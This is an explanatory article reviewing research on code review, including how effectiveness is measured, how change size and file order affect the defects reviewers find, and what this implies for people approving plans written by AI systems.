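# How author descriptions and change size affect code review, and what this predicts for people approving AI-written plans

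## What is code review, and how can anyone tell whether it works?

In code review, a second developer reads new or altered code before a team accepts it. Companies use it, and so do open-source projects, whose code anyone may read. The usual purpose is to catch mistakes before they reach users, but reviewers also check readability, and colleagues learn from reading each other's work. The reviewer reads a change, which is the set of edits an author submits at one time.

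People who work with AI systems now have a similar task. Some of these systems write a plan, an ordered list of proposed steps, and show it to a person before acting. Approving the plan gives the system permission to proceed, and the person often relies on the system's own account of what the steps will do. Researchers have studied code review for fifty years, so their findings are a reasonable place to look for predictions about how well such approval works.

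### One change, from submission to acceptance

Suppose an online shop charges 4.90 euros for shipping, and its owners want free shipping for orders of 50 euros or more. A developer edits the function that computes the cost. The reviewer sees the edit as a diff, a line-by-line display in which a minus sign marks a line that the change removes and a plus sign a line that it adds:

```
  def shipping_cost(total):
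-     return 4.90
+     return 0 if total > 50 else 4.90
```

The author submits the diff with a written description of the change, in this case "Free shipping for orders of 50 euros or more." On GitHub, a website where developers store and share code, the change, its title and its description together make up a pull request.

The reviewer points out that the code still charges shipping on an order of exactly 50 euros, because it tests for "more than 50" when the description says "50 or more". The reviewer also asks the author to give the number 50 a name, so that other developers can find the free-shipping limit. The author fixes both points and submits the code again. In *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects*, Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues (2014) call each submission and its review a review round. A change may need one round or many. This time the reviewer approves, and the author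 merges the change, which means adding it to the shared code that everyone works from. *A Roadmap for Modern Code Review*, a survey by Yang, Gao and colleagues of 327 studies from 2013 to 2025, gives much the same sequence as the general pattern.

The accepted change is still wrong. A function in another file passes the total in cents, so every order of 50 cents or more now ships free. A reviewer can notice this only by reading the new line together with that function, which the diff doesn't show. Researchers call such a fault a delocalized defect. If someone fixes it months later, the fix will reveal a latent bug, meaning one that passed review.

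### From inspection meetings to single changes

Code review was once a much heavier process than it is now. Fagan (1976), in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, described a procedure from IBM with five operations: an overview for the group, individual preparation, a meeting to find errors, rework by the author and a follow-up check. Four people made a good team, each with a fixed role, and a reader talked them through every piece of logic. The moderator noted each error and stopped attempts to solve it on the spot. Sessions ran for two hours at most, because teams found fewer errors after that. For systems software, the whole procedure took 90 to 100 person-hours. Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, say inspection did not spread everywhere because it took so much time and coordination. They use "modern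 code review" for the lighter practice now common in companies and open-source projects, which is informal, relies on a software tool and happens regularly. Usually there is no meeting, and each reviewer opens a single change when convenient. No rule requires them to cover every line.

Fagan's moderators counted errors by type and severity, and could compare one inspection with the next. Modern reviews don't produce these counts, so researchers have to work out how well a review went from its comments and timestamps.

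### Three ratios that are easy to confuse

Suppose the shipping rule had been part of a larger change of 200 lines with five defects, and the reviewer had found two of them in half an hour.

| Measure | Formula | Invented review |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | defects found ÷ defects present | 2 ÷ 5 = 40% |
| Efficiency | defects found ÷ hours of reviewing | 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4 per hour |
| Defect density | (defects found ÷ lines reviewed) × 1,000 | (2 ÷ 200) × 1,000 = 10 per 1,000 lines |

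The first two definitions come from *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, by Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli. A review can score high on one measure and low on the other. A reviewer who skims the same change for five minutes and spots one glaring mistake has an efficiency of 12 defects per hour but an effectiveness of 20%. Older texts can be confusing because Fagan's "error detection efficiency" is what researchers now call effectiveness.

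Defect density, the measure used in an often-quoted study of reviews at the network company Cisco, equals effectiveness multiplied by the number of defects present per 1,000 lines. In the invented review, that is 0.4 × 25 = 10. If another change of 200 lines contains only two defects and the reviewer finds both, the density is again 10, but the effectiveness is 100%. So when density is lower in one group of changes than in another, the reviewers may have missed a larger share of the defects, or the code may have had fewer defects per line. Differences in density reflect differences in effectiveness only when the number of defects present per line stays constant.

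Effectiveness, the share of existing defects that reviewers find, is the ratio that matters most for the question of what reviewers miss, but it is hard to measure because nobody knows how many defects were present. Fagan estimated the total by adding the errors that turned up later. In a business program at the insurer Aetna, inspections of the design and the code found 38 errors per 1,000 statements. Later testing found another 8, and six months of use revealed none, so inspections had caught 38 of 46, or about 82%. The true figure may be lower, because the total leaves out any errors that nobody ran into. Fagan also used effectiveness to estimate how many errors remain after an inspection. For example, if inspections find half of all errors and one of them has found ten, about ten remain. This works only for a team that already knows its effectiveness and can count on it to hold steady.

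### What studies count instead

Experimenters can plant a known number of defects in a change and count how many each reviewer reports, as Baum and colleagues did with code from an open-source system. This lets them calculate effectiveness, the share of defects found, which a project's review records do not allow. But the setup is somewhat artificial. Planted defects may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones, and participants know that they are being watched. Fagan already worried that people might work better than usual because they were being studied.

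In ordinary work, the nearest equivalent is the number of defects that reviewers log, which depends on what they count as a defect. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, found three definitions in the literature. The narrowest covers only what makes a program fail or give unsatisfactory results when it runs. A wider one includes any incorrect code, even if it never causes a failure, and the widest includes any departure from quality. The shop's reviewer found one defect under the narrowest definition and two under the widest, because the widest also includes the unnamed 50. Reviewers also log false alarms, which made up 22% of the findings in an earlier study of 130 inspection sessions that Mäntylä and Lassenius cite.

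Comments are far easier to collect, but counting them is a poor substitute for counting defects. In two open-source projects, Beller and colleagues found that 7% to 35% of review comments led to no change in the code, and that 10% to 22% of the changes made during review did not respond to any written comment. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) points out that even when an author acts on a comment, the fix may be incomplete or later reversed. Some discussion also goes unrecorded. The Microsoft reviewers whom Bacchelli and Bird interviewed went to talk to the author in person 20% to 40% of the time. More recent counts also include many comments written by AI. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that AI agents wrote 72% of the review comments on pull requests by other AI agents, and that about a quarter of the human comments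 there were commands to an agent. Comment counts from roughly the last two years may therefore reveal little about human reviewers unless they are separated by who wrote the comments.

Time measures have a different weakness in that they are an unreliable guide to effort. *An Empirical Study on the Amount of Changes Required for Merge Request* (2025) raises this objection, because developers write and review other code during the same hours. *Group versus Individual Review Requests* (2026), on the Firefox browser, distinguishes the time to a reviewer's first response, the time to acceptance and the time to merge. It prefers time to acceptance because merging involves delays that reviewers do not cause. None of these times measures attention, so a quick approval might mean that the change was simple or that the reviewer read it carelessly.

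Acceptance shows that a reviewer was satisfied or gave way, not that the code was right. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) describes research on "rubber-stamp" reviews, in which people approve changes without scrutiny, and cites an estimate that 14% of reviews are shallow. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study of Mozilla, the organization behind Firefox, in which 54% of reviews missed bugs in the commits (recorded changes) they approved. Both figures are secondhand and depend on how the original researchers defined a shallow review or a missed bug, but the Mozilla figure makes it hard to treat acceptance as proof of quality.

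Later bug fixes are the one measure from ordinary records that bears directly on what reviewers miss. Researchers trace a fix back to the change that introduced the bug, and conclude that the review of that change missed it. The Firefox study similarly marks each change that developers later identified as the cause of a regression, a bug that got past review and broke something. This measure leaves out bugs that nobody has noticed or fixed, and people probably find bugs sooner in heavily used code. It also counts only the bugs reviewers missed, not the ones they caught. A large change may have more bugs left after review than a small one because it had more to begin with, even if reviewers caught the same share of both.

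### What reviewers find, and what they find hard

Most of the problems that code reviewers find would not make a program misbehave. Mäntylä and Lassenius classified 388 findings from nine reviews at a software company and 371 from 23 student reviews. After they removed false alarms, 77% of the company's defects and 85% of the students' concerned what they call evolvability, which is how easily the next developer can understand and alter the code. Examples include confusing names, missing explanations, and duplicated or badly placed code. Beller and colleagues examined more than 1,400 changes that authors made during review and found that 69% to 81% were of this kind. These changes are useful in software that people will maintain for years, but they are little evidence of whether reviewers catch faults in behavior.

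The ratio of roughly three to one does not hold in every study. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) sorted the comments from 18,000 reviews into six themes, and correctness and reliability made up 44% of the human comments. *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (2026) puts functional correctness, logic and features at 38.5% of about 19,000 comments on pull requests by AI agents. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) found that 76% of the reviews by CodeRabbit, a commercial AI tool, concerned function, the reverse of the older ratio. Developers rejected more than half of them. These studies define their categories differently, which may explain part of the contrast with the older work.

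The mix of findings doesn't show how effective review is, because reviewers who mostly discuss names may be missing faults or may have few faults to find. Bacchelli and Bird studied code review at Microsoft, where they observed and interviewed 17 developers, classified 570 review comments and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. In both surveys, 44% ranked finding defects as their top reason for reviewing. Yet only 14% of the comments dealt with defects, while 29% suggested improvements to the code. Of the 78 defect comments, 65 concerned logic, mostly simple slips such as an overlooked corner case.

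Their explanation is that finding defects takes more understanding than reviewers usually have. The programmers rated finding defects as the purpose of review that requires the most understanding, well above code improvement. A reviewer can object to a misleading name after glancing at the line, but must know where the total comes from to object that it is in cents. In the interviews, the clearest difficulty was understanding the change and the reason for it, and complaints about lack of time tended to lead back to this. In the survey, 91% said that unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82% said that reviewers who know the files give different feedback, which they mostly described as deeper and more likely to expose subtle defects.

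The explanation is plausible but rests largely on what developers at one company believed about their own work. Bacchelli and Bird did not test whether reviewers who understood a change better found a larger share of its defects. They also sampled comments only from discussions containing at least two comments, which excluded single comments that drew no further discussion.

More recent data confirm that reviewers use knowledge from beyond the diff. In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Farrag (2026) examined 92,042 comments on pull requests by AI agents and found that 6.5% named an existing part of the program that the change had not touched. The true share is probably higher, because the automatic method for detecting these references misses many of them.

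At Microsoft, reviewers who owned the files being changed often skipped the description and went straight to the code. Reviewers who were new to the files used the description to learn what had changed and why, so those who relied most on the author's account were the least able to check it. Some developers distrusted descriptions because an author may make several changes and mention only one.

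## What do review records show about large changes?

A reviewer has to understand a change to find its faults, and a long change is usually harder to understand than a short one. Many teams therefore ask developers to keep their changes small. People often support this practice with numbers from the study of reviews at Cisco, which ended in May 2006.

### The Cisco study

Smart Bear, a software company, studied 2,500 code reviews by 50 Cisco developers over ten months. It reported the results in *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, an article on AgileConnection, a website for software developers. The reviews covered 3.2 million lines of code for MeetingPlace, Cisco's audio and video conferencing system. Smart Bear also made the review tool that Cisco used. Its founder, Jason Cohen, told the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's that the developers worked in San Jose, Boulder, Hyderabad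 and Budapest, without meetings, printouts or stopwatches.

Cisco's server rejected unreviewed changes. Reviewers saw the old and new code side by side, and could click on a line to comment on it or log a defect. The author fixed the defects and uploaded the files again. A review ended only when all the reviewers agreed that no defects remained. The tool recorded how many lines each review covered, how many hours people spent on it and how many defects they logged.

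Smart Bear did not fully trust the logged defects, so its analysts drew 300 of the 2,500 reviews at random and counted defects by reading the discussions, according to *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, Conley's blog post about the company's longer account of the study. They included any code change that would not have happened without the review, so a better variable name counted as much as a crash. Reviewers found no defects in 61% of these reviews. The average was 32 defects per 1,000 lines, and the reviews with any defects ranged from 10 to 130. The AgileConnection article also mentions a random sample of 300 reviews, but says that the code authors had annotated the code in all of them, and annotated reviews turned up unusually few defects. It is unclear whether the two accounts describe the same sample.

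Defect density fell steeply once a change exceeded 200 lines. Smart Bear recommended keeping each review under 200 lines, with a maximum of 400. Cisco's 2,500 reviews covered 3.2 million lines, an average of 1,280 each, so at least some far exceeded that maximum.

Defect density also fell as reviewers read faster. Conley quotes a finding that reviewers who covered fewer than 400 lines an hour found more defects than average, while above 450 lines an hour, defect density was below average in 87% of cases. Smart Bear put the limit on reading speed at 400 to 500 lines an hour and added that someone who gets through more than 1,000 is probably not looking at the code at all.

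The advice to stop after about 60 minutes has a weaker basis. The AgileConnection article derives it from the other two limits, since 400 lines at 400 lines an hour take one hour. It adds that concentration generally drops after 60 to 90 minutes, and treats the agreement as a sign that the whole study is credible. But the calculation would give one hour regardless of when reviewers lost concentration. According to Conley, the longer account reports a sharp drop in effectiveness after about an hour. It also reports that reviewers found defects at a constant hourly rate, with fewer than 20 defects an hour in 94% of reviews, regardless of size. Both findings can be true only if few reviews lasted much longer than an hour, or if the rate was less constant than it sounds.

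Smart Bear had a commercial interest in showing that quick reviews with its tool work well, but no obvious interest in any particular size limit. The larger concern about the 200-line figure is therefore whether defect density is good evidence for it.

### Size limits elsewhere

Other organizations have similar rules. Kudrjavets and Rastogi (2023), in *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?*, collected published guidelines and found that most ask for changes that are "small", "isolated" or "reasonable", without giving a number. Google's guide describes 100 lines as usually a reasonable size and 1,000 lines as usually too large. The Linux project accepts changes of at most 100 lines each to its stable releases.

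Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's browser, advises contributors to keep changes below 500 lines, including tests, though this is a tip and not a formal policy. It explains that reviewers must refamiliarize themselves with a change after each round of review, and that reading a long change line by line is tiring. Under this guidance, the acceptable size also depends on the kind of code. For example, 200 lines of ordinary code with 600 lines of tests might be fine if the tests follow a regular pattern.

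Developers say they would accept much larger changes than these guidelines suggest. Kudrjavets and Rastogi surveyed 75 developers, most with more than ten years of experience, and the median answer for the largest acceptable change was 800 lines. Commercial and open-source developers gave similar answers. But someone may accept an 800-line change without expecting to review it well.

### Why falling density proves less than it seems to

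The AgileConnection article uses density, the number of defects found per line, to measure effectiveness, the share of defects found. It first compares two reviewers who read the same code and counts the one who finds more defects as more effective. That comparison is sound because both face the same defects. The article then uses density to compare reviews of different sizes, although the changes may not contain the same number of defects per line.

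Suppose reviewers find five defects in a change of 200 lines and five in another of 1,000. The density of defects found drops from 25 per 1,000 lines to 5, but whether the review of the larger change was less effective depends on how many defects that change contained.

| | Small change, 200 lines | Large change, 1,000 lines, if equally faulty | Large change, 1,000 lines, if less faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
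| Defects found | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Found per 1,000 lines | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| Present per 1,000 lines | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| Defects present | 8 | 40 | 8 |
| Effectiveness | 62.5% | 12.5% | 62.5% |

If both changes contained 40 defects per 1,000 lines, the reviewers of the large one missed 35 of its 40 defects. If the large change contained only eight defects, they did exactly as well as the reviewers of the small one. Only the top two rows of the table come from review records.

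Large changes could plausibly contain fewer defects per line than small ones. For example, a developer who renames a function used in 80 files will change hundreds of lines with little chance of a mistake in any of them. Smart Bear's rule of thumb is to expect at least 50 defects per 1,000 lines in new code and perhaps 20 to 30 in mature code. If the larger changes at Cisco contained more mature code, the number of defects found per line could have halved even if people reviewed just as well. If large changes instead contained more defects per line than small ones, the fall in defects found per line would understate how much reviewers missed.

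The wide definition of a defect allows another possible explanation. A reviewer facing 1,000 lines may ignore awkward names and look only for serious faults. Defect density would then fall even if they caught as many serious faults as before.

The speed result has its own problem. Defect density is the number of defects found per hour divided by the number of lines read per hour, times 1,000, so it must fall as speed rises if the hourly rate of finding defects is constant. Smart Bear tells teams to expect about 15 defects an hour. At that rate, density is 50 defects per 1,000 lines for someone who reads 300 lines an hour, 30 at 500 lines and 15 at 1,000. A constant rate would still give some support to the advice to slow down, since it suggests that the number of defects people find depends on the time they spend and not on the number of lines they cover. But reviewers probably also read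 faster when code is simple, and simple code has fewer defects to find.

According to Conley's summary, Smart Bear found no clear relation between the size of a change and how fast people read it, and the hourly defect rate did not depend on size either. If neither did, defect density, which is the hourly rate divided by reading speed, should not have varied much with size. Yet the study's main result is that density fell above 200 lines. The data were widely scattered, which may have hidden a real relation in one of the comparisons, but the findings fit together too loosely to support a precise boundary at 200 or 400 lines.

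Reviewers may still be less effective on large changes. Baum and colleagues, who planted the defects themselves, found that reviewers were more effective on smaller changes. The Cisco records are compatible with that result, but they could have looked much the same if change size had no effect on reviewers' effectiveness.

### What reviewers write about larger changes

Dos Santos and Nunes had far more comments to study than Smart Bear did. Their 2018 paper, *Investigating the effectiveness of peer code review in distributed software development*, covers 8,329 reviews and 39,237 comments from 72 weeks of work by 201 developers in four cities, at a company that writes the operating system for routers and switches. They sorted the reviews into 13 groups by the number of lines added or modified.

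Larger changes took longer to get through review, but not in proportion to their size. Changes of 601 to 800 lines took about twice as long as changes of 61 to 80 lines, which are a tenth as large. On larger changes, a smaller share of invited reviewers took part, especially above 600 lines, and those who did left fewer messages relative to the amount of code. Dos Santos and Nunes suggest that large changes intimidate reviewers, who get no credit for the extra hours.

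The drop in messages could occur even if every reviewer did the same thing on every change, because Dos Santos and Nunes counted messages per 100 lines. They counted a vote to approve or reject as a message, so one approval amounts to five messages per 100 lines on a 20-line change but only 0.1 on a 1,000-line change. Kudrjavets and Rastogi cite earlier research in which larger changes drew more comments in total, and both results can be right.

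The way reviewers were invited, rather than intimidation, may also explain the fall in participation. The company's review tool automatically invited the people who had last edited the changed files. A change to many files probably went to more people with little interest in it, and that alone would have lowered the share who responded.

The time figures are harder to explain away. They measure calendar days, and most of that time may be waiting rather than reading. But if reading time grew as slowly as calendar time, reviewers spent about a fifth as long on each line of the larger changes as on each line of the smaller ones.

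Rigby, German and colleagues (2014), in *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects*, estimated how the total amount of criticism grows with the size of a change. They studied six projects that reviewed code by email, including Linux and the web server Apache. Reviewers on these projects customarily quote the diff and write each objection directly below the lines it concerns, so the researchers counted each place where new text interrupted the quoted code and called it an issue. The count includes questions and mistaken objections, so it is not a count of defects.

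Larger changes produced only slightly more issues. With the number of reviewers and everyone's experience held equal, doubling a change from 17 lines to 34 raised the number of issues by 12%, so the number of issues per line fell by 44%. In the model, the number of issues grows with the 0.17th power of the number of lines, so a change ten times as long would draw only about 48% more issues. Doubling the number of reviewers raised the number of issues by about 46%, much more than doubling the size did.

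The changes were small, with project medians ranging from 11 to 32 lines, well under the size that Smart Bear considered safe. The model fits a smooth curve, so it could not have revealed a threshold at 200 lines. But it suggests that reviewers were already writing less per line as a change grew from a dozen lines to a few dozen.

Part of this flatness comes from how Rigby and colleagues selected the reviews. They left out every change that got no reply, so each review in the data has at least one issue, and the median was only one or two. The data therefore lacks small changes that nobody objected to, which would have lowered the average for small changes. The omission is large in some projects. Developers ignored 66% of the changes sent to FreeBSD, an operating system, but only 3% of those sent to Subversion, a tool for storing code. In interviews for related research, developers said they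 would rather ignore a change than rush through it. Studying only the reviews that happened may therefore make reviewing look more careful than it would be if developers had to review every change.

Comments on larger changes may also be less useful to the author. In *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews*, Bosu, Greiler and Bird (2015) asked seven Microsoft developers to rate comments on their own changes. The researchers used these ratings and 844 comments they classified themselves to build a program that identifies useful comments, partly by checking whether the author later edited nearby code. They then ran it on about 1.5 million comments from five Microsoft projects and found that the share of useful comments fell as the number of files in a change rose. Dos Santos and Nunes report that the share dropped by 10% in some of the projects between changes to one file and changes to 40.

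That drop is modest for a fortyfold difference, and it is in the share of comments that are useful. If a change to 40 files draws twice as many comments, the author still receives more useful ones in total. The developers in the interviews did not count a question as useful if the reviewer asked it only to understand the code. Reviewers probably need to ask more of these questions about larger changes, which would lower the share of useful comments even if reviewers pointed out just as many faults. Developers also told Bacchelli and Bird that understanding the change is the hard part of reviewing it, which fits this explanation.

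### Bugs that surface later

In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy used later bug fixes to look for what reviewers missed, since comments record what they noticed. Their September 2026 analysis covers 330,343 pull requests that each changed at least two files, in 182 open-source projects. They measured size in files rather than lines. Because GitHub lists a pull request's files alphabetically, they also asked whether files near the end of the list fare worse.

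For each file, they put the accepted pull requests that changed it in order. If the next pull request fixed a bug in that file, they labeled the file as having had a latent bug. They recognized bug fixes by words such as "bug", "fix", "error" and "crash" in the developers' notes.

Each additional file in a pull request cut the odds that a given file drew any comment by about 8.7%. The effect compounds, so ten more files cut the odds by about 60%, which would lower a 50% chance of a comment to about 29%. As with messages per 100 lines, some of this is arithmetic, because a reviewer who always commented on three files would leave a larger share of a long list without comment. Rahman and colleagues also point out that a file without comments may be correct, or the reviewer may have read it silently or skipped it.

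The share of files with a latent bug rose from 56.7% at the first position in the list to 61.5% at the thirtieth. The correlation is very weak, at about 0.02. The comparison also mixes position with size, because only pull requests with at least 30 files have a thirtieth position. And many reviewers do not follow the list's alphabetical order. In an earlier survey of 1,355 developers by the same researchers, 57.6% said they used a different order.

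The latent-bug rate was over 60% in pull requests with two or three files, fell to 35.1% at ten files and rose back above 59% in those with more than 20. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small pull requests give reviewers too little context, while very large ones divide their attention among too many files.

Taken literally, these rates mean that smaller pull requests are not always safer. Suppose a developer has to change 20 files. At a rate of 59%, a single pull request would leave about 12 files with latent bugs. Ten pull requests of two files each, at 60%, would also leave 12. Two pull requests of ten files each would leave only seven in total.

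The measure is too loose to support that conclusion. It labels 57.5% of the files as having had a latent bug, which is implausibly high as a rate of missed bugs. One reason is that the total includes only files that were changed again in a later pull request, so it omits files that worked and needed no further changes. The later fix may also concern an older bug, or a requirement that did not exist at the time of the review. Two experienced developers checked 384 of the notes and agreed with the labels at least 96% of the time, but this confirms only that the notes were about fixing bugs, not that the earlier reviewer could have found those bugs.

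The high rate among small pull requests also has a likely cause unrelated to reviewers. Bug fixes are often small and tend to land in files that break often, so the next change to such a file may well be another fix, however carefully someone read the last one. Rahman and colleagues did not adjust for how complicated the files were or how often developers changed them, and they advise against treating ten files as a target. Their data also leave out pull requests that changed a single file, and a pull request with two files may still contain 1,000 lines. Size may matter more than the weak correlations suggest, because labels this noisy would hide a stronger relation.

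Their point about context is still a good reason not to split changes mechanically. In the online shop's free-shipping change, the bug came from a function in another file that passed the order total in cents. If a developer had written both functions at the same time, a single pull request would have shown both to the same reviewer, while two smaller pull requests might each have looked correct.

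## What do experiments with planted defects show about size?

Researchers who plant defects in code can measure what share of them reviewers find, which can't be determined from project records. They can also give many people the same code. The drawback is that participants review unfamiliar code, for a researcher rather than for their own team.

### One small change and two larger ones

Baum and colleagues ran the most direct test of how change size affects review. Fifty people completed it, 46 of them professional developers, in a median time of 84 minutes. Each person reviewed three changes in a web browser, with no time limit. The page resembled ordinary review tools, with a short description at the top and the old and new code side by side below. All three changes came from jEdit, an open-source text editor that none of the participants had worked on. The researchers told participants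 to look only for faults in the program's behavior and to report anything suspicious, even if they weren't sure.

The small change let users rearrange the columns in jEdit's file browser. One of the larger changes let users combine two kinds of text search. The other was a refactoring, which reorganizes code without altering what the program is supposed to do, and much of it was moved code. The researchers planted most of the defects, including misspelled messages, a missing boundary check and a fault that could make the program stall. Three others were already in the original code. Everyone reviewed the small change first. Half of the participants then got the refactoring before the search feature, and the other half got the search feature first.

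| | Small change | Search feature | Refactoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines shown | 31 | 233 | 490 |
| Defects present | 3 | 10 | 9 |
| Defects found, on average | 1.76 | 3.50 | 3.16 |
| Effectiveness | 59% | 35% | 35% |
| Minutes spent, on average | 8.5 | 26.9 | 23.9 |
| Seconds per line | 16 | 7 | 3 |
| Defects found per 1,000 lines | 57 | 15 | 6 |

Reviewers found 59% of the defects in the small change and 35% in each of the larger ones. They also found fewer defects per hour in the larger changes, 9.5 compared with 15.7 in the small one.

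The bottom row of the table shows that defect density, the measure in the Cisco study, can be misleading. Reviewers found about a ninth as many defects per line in the refactoring as in the small change, but their effectiveness fell by two-fifths. They also found less than half as many defects per line in the refactoring as in the search feature, although they found the same share of the defects in both, because the refactoring had fewer defects per line.

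### The same mistake in a small and a large change

These averages depend heavily on which defects each change contained. If the small change had easier ones, reviewers would have done better on it regardless of its length. Baum and colleagues therefore looked separately at one kind of mistake, passing two values to a function in the wrong order, which occurred in both the small change and the refactoring. In the small change, a new function that moves a column takes the column's old position followed by its new one, but the code that calls it passes the new position first. Neither piece looks wrong by itself, so a reviewer has to remember the order from one while reading the other. This makes it a delocalized defect, like the online shop's order total in cents.

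Delocalized defects are probably not rare. Baum and colleagues cite earlier researchers who argued that these defects became more common with object-oriented programming. That style divides a program into many units that call on each other, so the code that serves a single purpose tends to be spread over several places.

Of the 50 participants, 38 (76%) found the swapped values in the small change. The refactoring contained two such swaps. Among the 25 people who reviewed it straight after the small change, nine (36%) found one swap and eight (32%) found the other. Everyone reviewed both changes, so the researchers could also compare each person's results. For the swap that nine people found, ten others had caught the mistake in the small change and then missed it in the refactoring, while nobody did the reverse. If size made no difference, a result that lopsided would occur about one time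 in a thousand.

This comparison is better evidence than the averages, though the match isn't perfect. The small change showed the function and the call to it in neighboring parts of a 31-line display. In the refactoring they could be much farther apart, and Baum and colleagues acknowledge that they did not account for this distance. Distance is arguably part of what makes a large change hard to review, but if it explains most of the drop, a long change that keeps related parts together may be less of a problem than these figures suggest.

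### How far the result carries

Participants always reviewed the small change first. They were still getting used to the tool and the code, which probably lowered their scores on it, but they were also fresher, which probably raised them. The design cannot separate these effects from the effect of size.

The code also contained far more defects than usual. The small change had almost one defect for every ten lines, and one participant said, "I am rarely exposed to code that bad". People who keep finding mistakes have good reason to go on looking. A reviewer at work may read hundreds of lines without finding any, and it is unclear whether size matters more or less there.

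Of the 92 people who submitted a review of the small change, 24 quit during the first larger review and 13 during the second. Those who quit had less practice at reviewing and had done worse on the small change. Their absence can't have created the gap between small and large changes, because the results compare the same 50 people on both. It may have made the gap look smaller, since the people who found the larger changes hardest are missing.

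The experiment used only three changes, so effectiveness could start to fall anywhere between 31 and 233 lines. It did not fall from 233 to 490 lines, which gives no support to a limit at 400. However, the search feature had more complicated logic than the refactoring, which may have canceled out the difference in length. Baum and colleagues did not try to separate size from complexity, and they wonder whether the equal scores were a coincidence or whether effectiveness levels off beyond a certain size.

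Earlier work supports the general direction of the result. A 1997 study by Raz and Yaung, which Baum and colleagues cite, found that inspectors of software designs in industry were more effective when they had less material to inspect.

### Why reviewers found less

Large changes may overload a reviewer's working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. In a test of working memory, 45 of the participants had to remember letters while doing arithmetic. Those with higher scores tended to find more of the delocalized defects, with a correlation of 0.24 (0 means no relation, and 1 means that both measures rank people in the same order). For all other defects, the correlation was about zero. Delocalized defects also account for much of the drop between the small and larger changes. Participants found 76% of them in the small change and 27% in the larger two, compared with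 50% and 38% of the other defects. This is consistent with large changes straining memory, but the small change contained only one delocalized defect and two others.

Baum and colleagues also tested whether the drop was larger for people with less working memory, as it should be if overload causes it. They found no reliable sign of this, but the test was weak because half of the participants scored 45 or more out of 50, which made them hard to tell apart. That leaves a modest correlation as the main evidence for overload.

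In another experiment, *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?*, Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues (2022) had 70 developers, most of them novice reviewers, review three changes. They measured the developers' cognitive load (the amount of working memory a task takes up) after each change. Developers under a higher load did better, although the researchers had expected them to do worse. A likely reason is that load depends on effort as well as difficulty, so someone who barely tries also reports a low load. The participants found few defects overall, which limits what the result can show.

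A simpler explanation is that people spend less time on each line of a large change. In the experiment by Baum and colleagues, reviewers spent about 16 seconds per line on the small change, seven on the search feature and three on the refactoring. Review time was also the strongest predictor of how many defects a person found, ahead of experience and working memory. Each additional 15 minutes of reviewing was associated with finding about one more of the 22 defects.

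Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, found a similar relation in records of developers who reviewed their own programs. In two data sets, of 371 and 246 programs, reviewing speed affected the share of defects removed even after they accounted for the developers' ability. At 200 lines an hour or less, developers found more than half of the defects in their code. This agrees well with the result for the small change, which participants reviewed at about 220 lines an hour with an effectiveness of 59%. But these developers chose their own speed, and careful people may both read slowly and find more defects for other reasons.

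Speed can't be the whole explanation either. Participants reviewed the search feature at about 520 lines an hour and the refactoring at about 1,230, yet were equally effective on both. Smart Bear doubted that people reviewing at the higher speed were looking at the code at all, but these reviewers still found a third of the defects. Moved code is probably quick to check, so each line of the refactoring may have needed less time.

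People may also have put less effort into the larger changes because they lost interest. Sixteen of the people who started the experiment worked for one company and took part individually in a quiet room. They found 43% of the defects, against 36% for those who took part online, and their reviewing time fell less between the two larger changes. Baum and colleagues see this as a sign of better motivation and less fatigue. The prizes may also have encouraged haste, because three participants won 200 euros each in a draw open only to those who found more defects per hour than average. Reviewers can raise that rate by moving on once they have found the easy defects, and a large change gives them more opportunity to do so.

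Fatigue is the easiest of these causes to check, because the order of the larger changes varied. Average reviewing time fell from 30 minutes on the first larger change to 21 on the second, and the average number of defects found fell from 3.7 to 3.0. Because time fell more than defects did, people found more defects per hour in the second review but missed a larger share. Tiredness or boredom probably explains some of this drop, but it does not explain much of the gap between small and large changes. The share of defects found was already down to about 39% in the first larger review, which participants began after only a short warm-up. People who reviewed the refactoring last were also no worse at finding its two swaps. Of that group, 40% found one swap and 32% found the other, compared with 36% and 32% of those who reviewed it earlier.

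These causes overlap. A bored or tired reviewer spends less time on each line, and so may one who has lost track of how the parts fit together and given up. Baum and colleagues could not tell whether reviewers were overloaded despite trying hard or decided to try less hard. An experiment could separate these explanations by fixing the time per line. If reviewers given 16 seconds per line on a 490-line change still missed most of the swapped values, lack of time would not be the reason. Baum's team let reviewers choose their own pace because they wanted to measure efficiency.

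### Same code, different order

Attention can also decline within a single review. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) tested this by changing only the order of the files. They asked 106 participants, most of them software developers, to review a change of about 250 lines in five files of similar length. One file gave no discount to customers at membership level 2, although according to the documentation levels 2 to 4 get 10% off. Another file left out the command that ends the calculation of UK shipping costs, so the program went on to double the price. The researchers randomly assigned 56 participants to see the discount file first and the shipping file last, and the other 50 to see them in the opposite order.

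The discount mistake was much harder to find in the last file.

| Position of the discount file | Found the mistake | Missed it | Probability of finding it | Odds of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 34 | 22 | 61% | 1.55 |
| Last | 18 | 32 | 36% | 0.56 |

Fregnan and colleagues report that participants had 64% lower odds of finding the mistake when its file came last. Odds are the number of people who found it divided by the number who missed it, and they fell from 1.55 to 0.56. The probability of finding it fell by less, from 61% to 36%, which is a drop of 25 percentage points, or about 41% in relative terms. People easily confuse odds and probability. Rahman and colleagues, for example, write that bugs in the first file were "64% more likely" to be detected than bugs in the last, when the correct figure is 69%. That error is small, but saying that reviewers were 64% less likely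 to find the mistake in the last file would exaggerate the loss considerably.

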